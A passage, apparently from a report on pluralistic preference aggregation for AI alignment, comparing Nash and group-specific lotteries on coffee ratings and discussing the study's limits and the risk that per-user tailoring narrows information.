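| **Equal chances for all four coffees** | 1.12 |
| **Lottery that depends on a person's groups** | 1.08 |

The single Nash lottery raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off with a coffee picked at random. The group-specific lotteries did best for every group. However, the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, so the benefit may be larger than it would be for other groups.

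This test used human ratings, but none of its methods used an ordinary reward model, and preferences among four coffees may not resemble preferences among AI responses. Huang and colleagues and Pásztor and colleagues give evidence that their methods beat ordinary reward models, but it comes mostly from AI judges, apart from the small gains on RewardBench 2. Dividing people into groups also has a drawback that can't be measured with coffee ratings. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.
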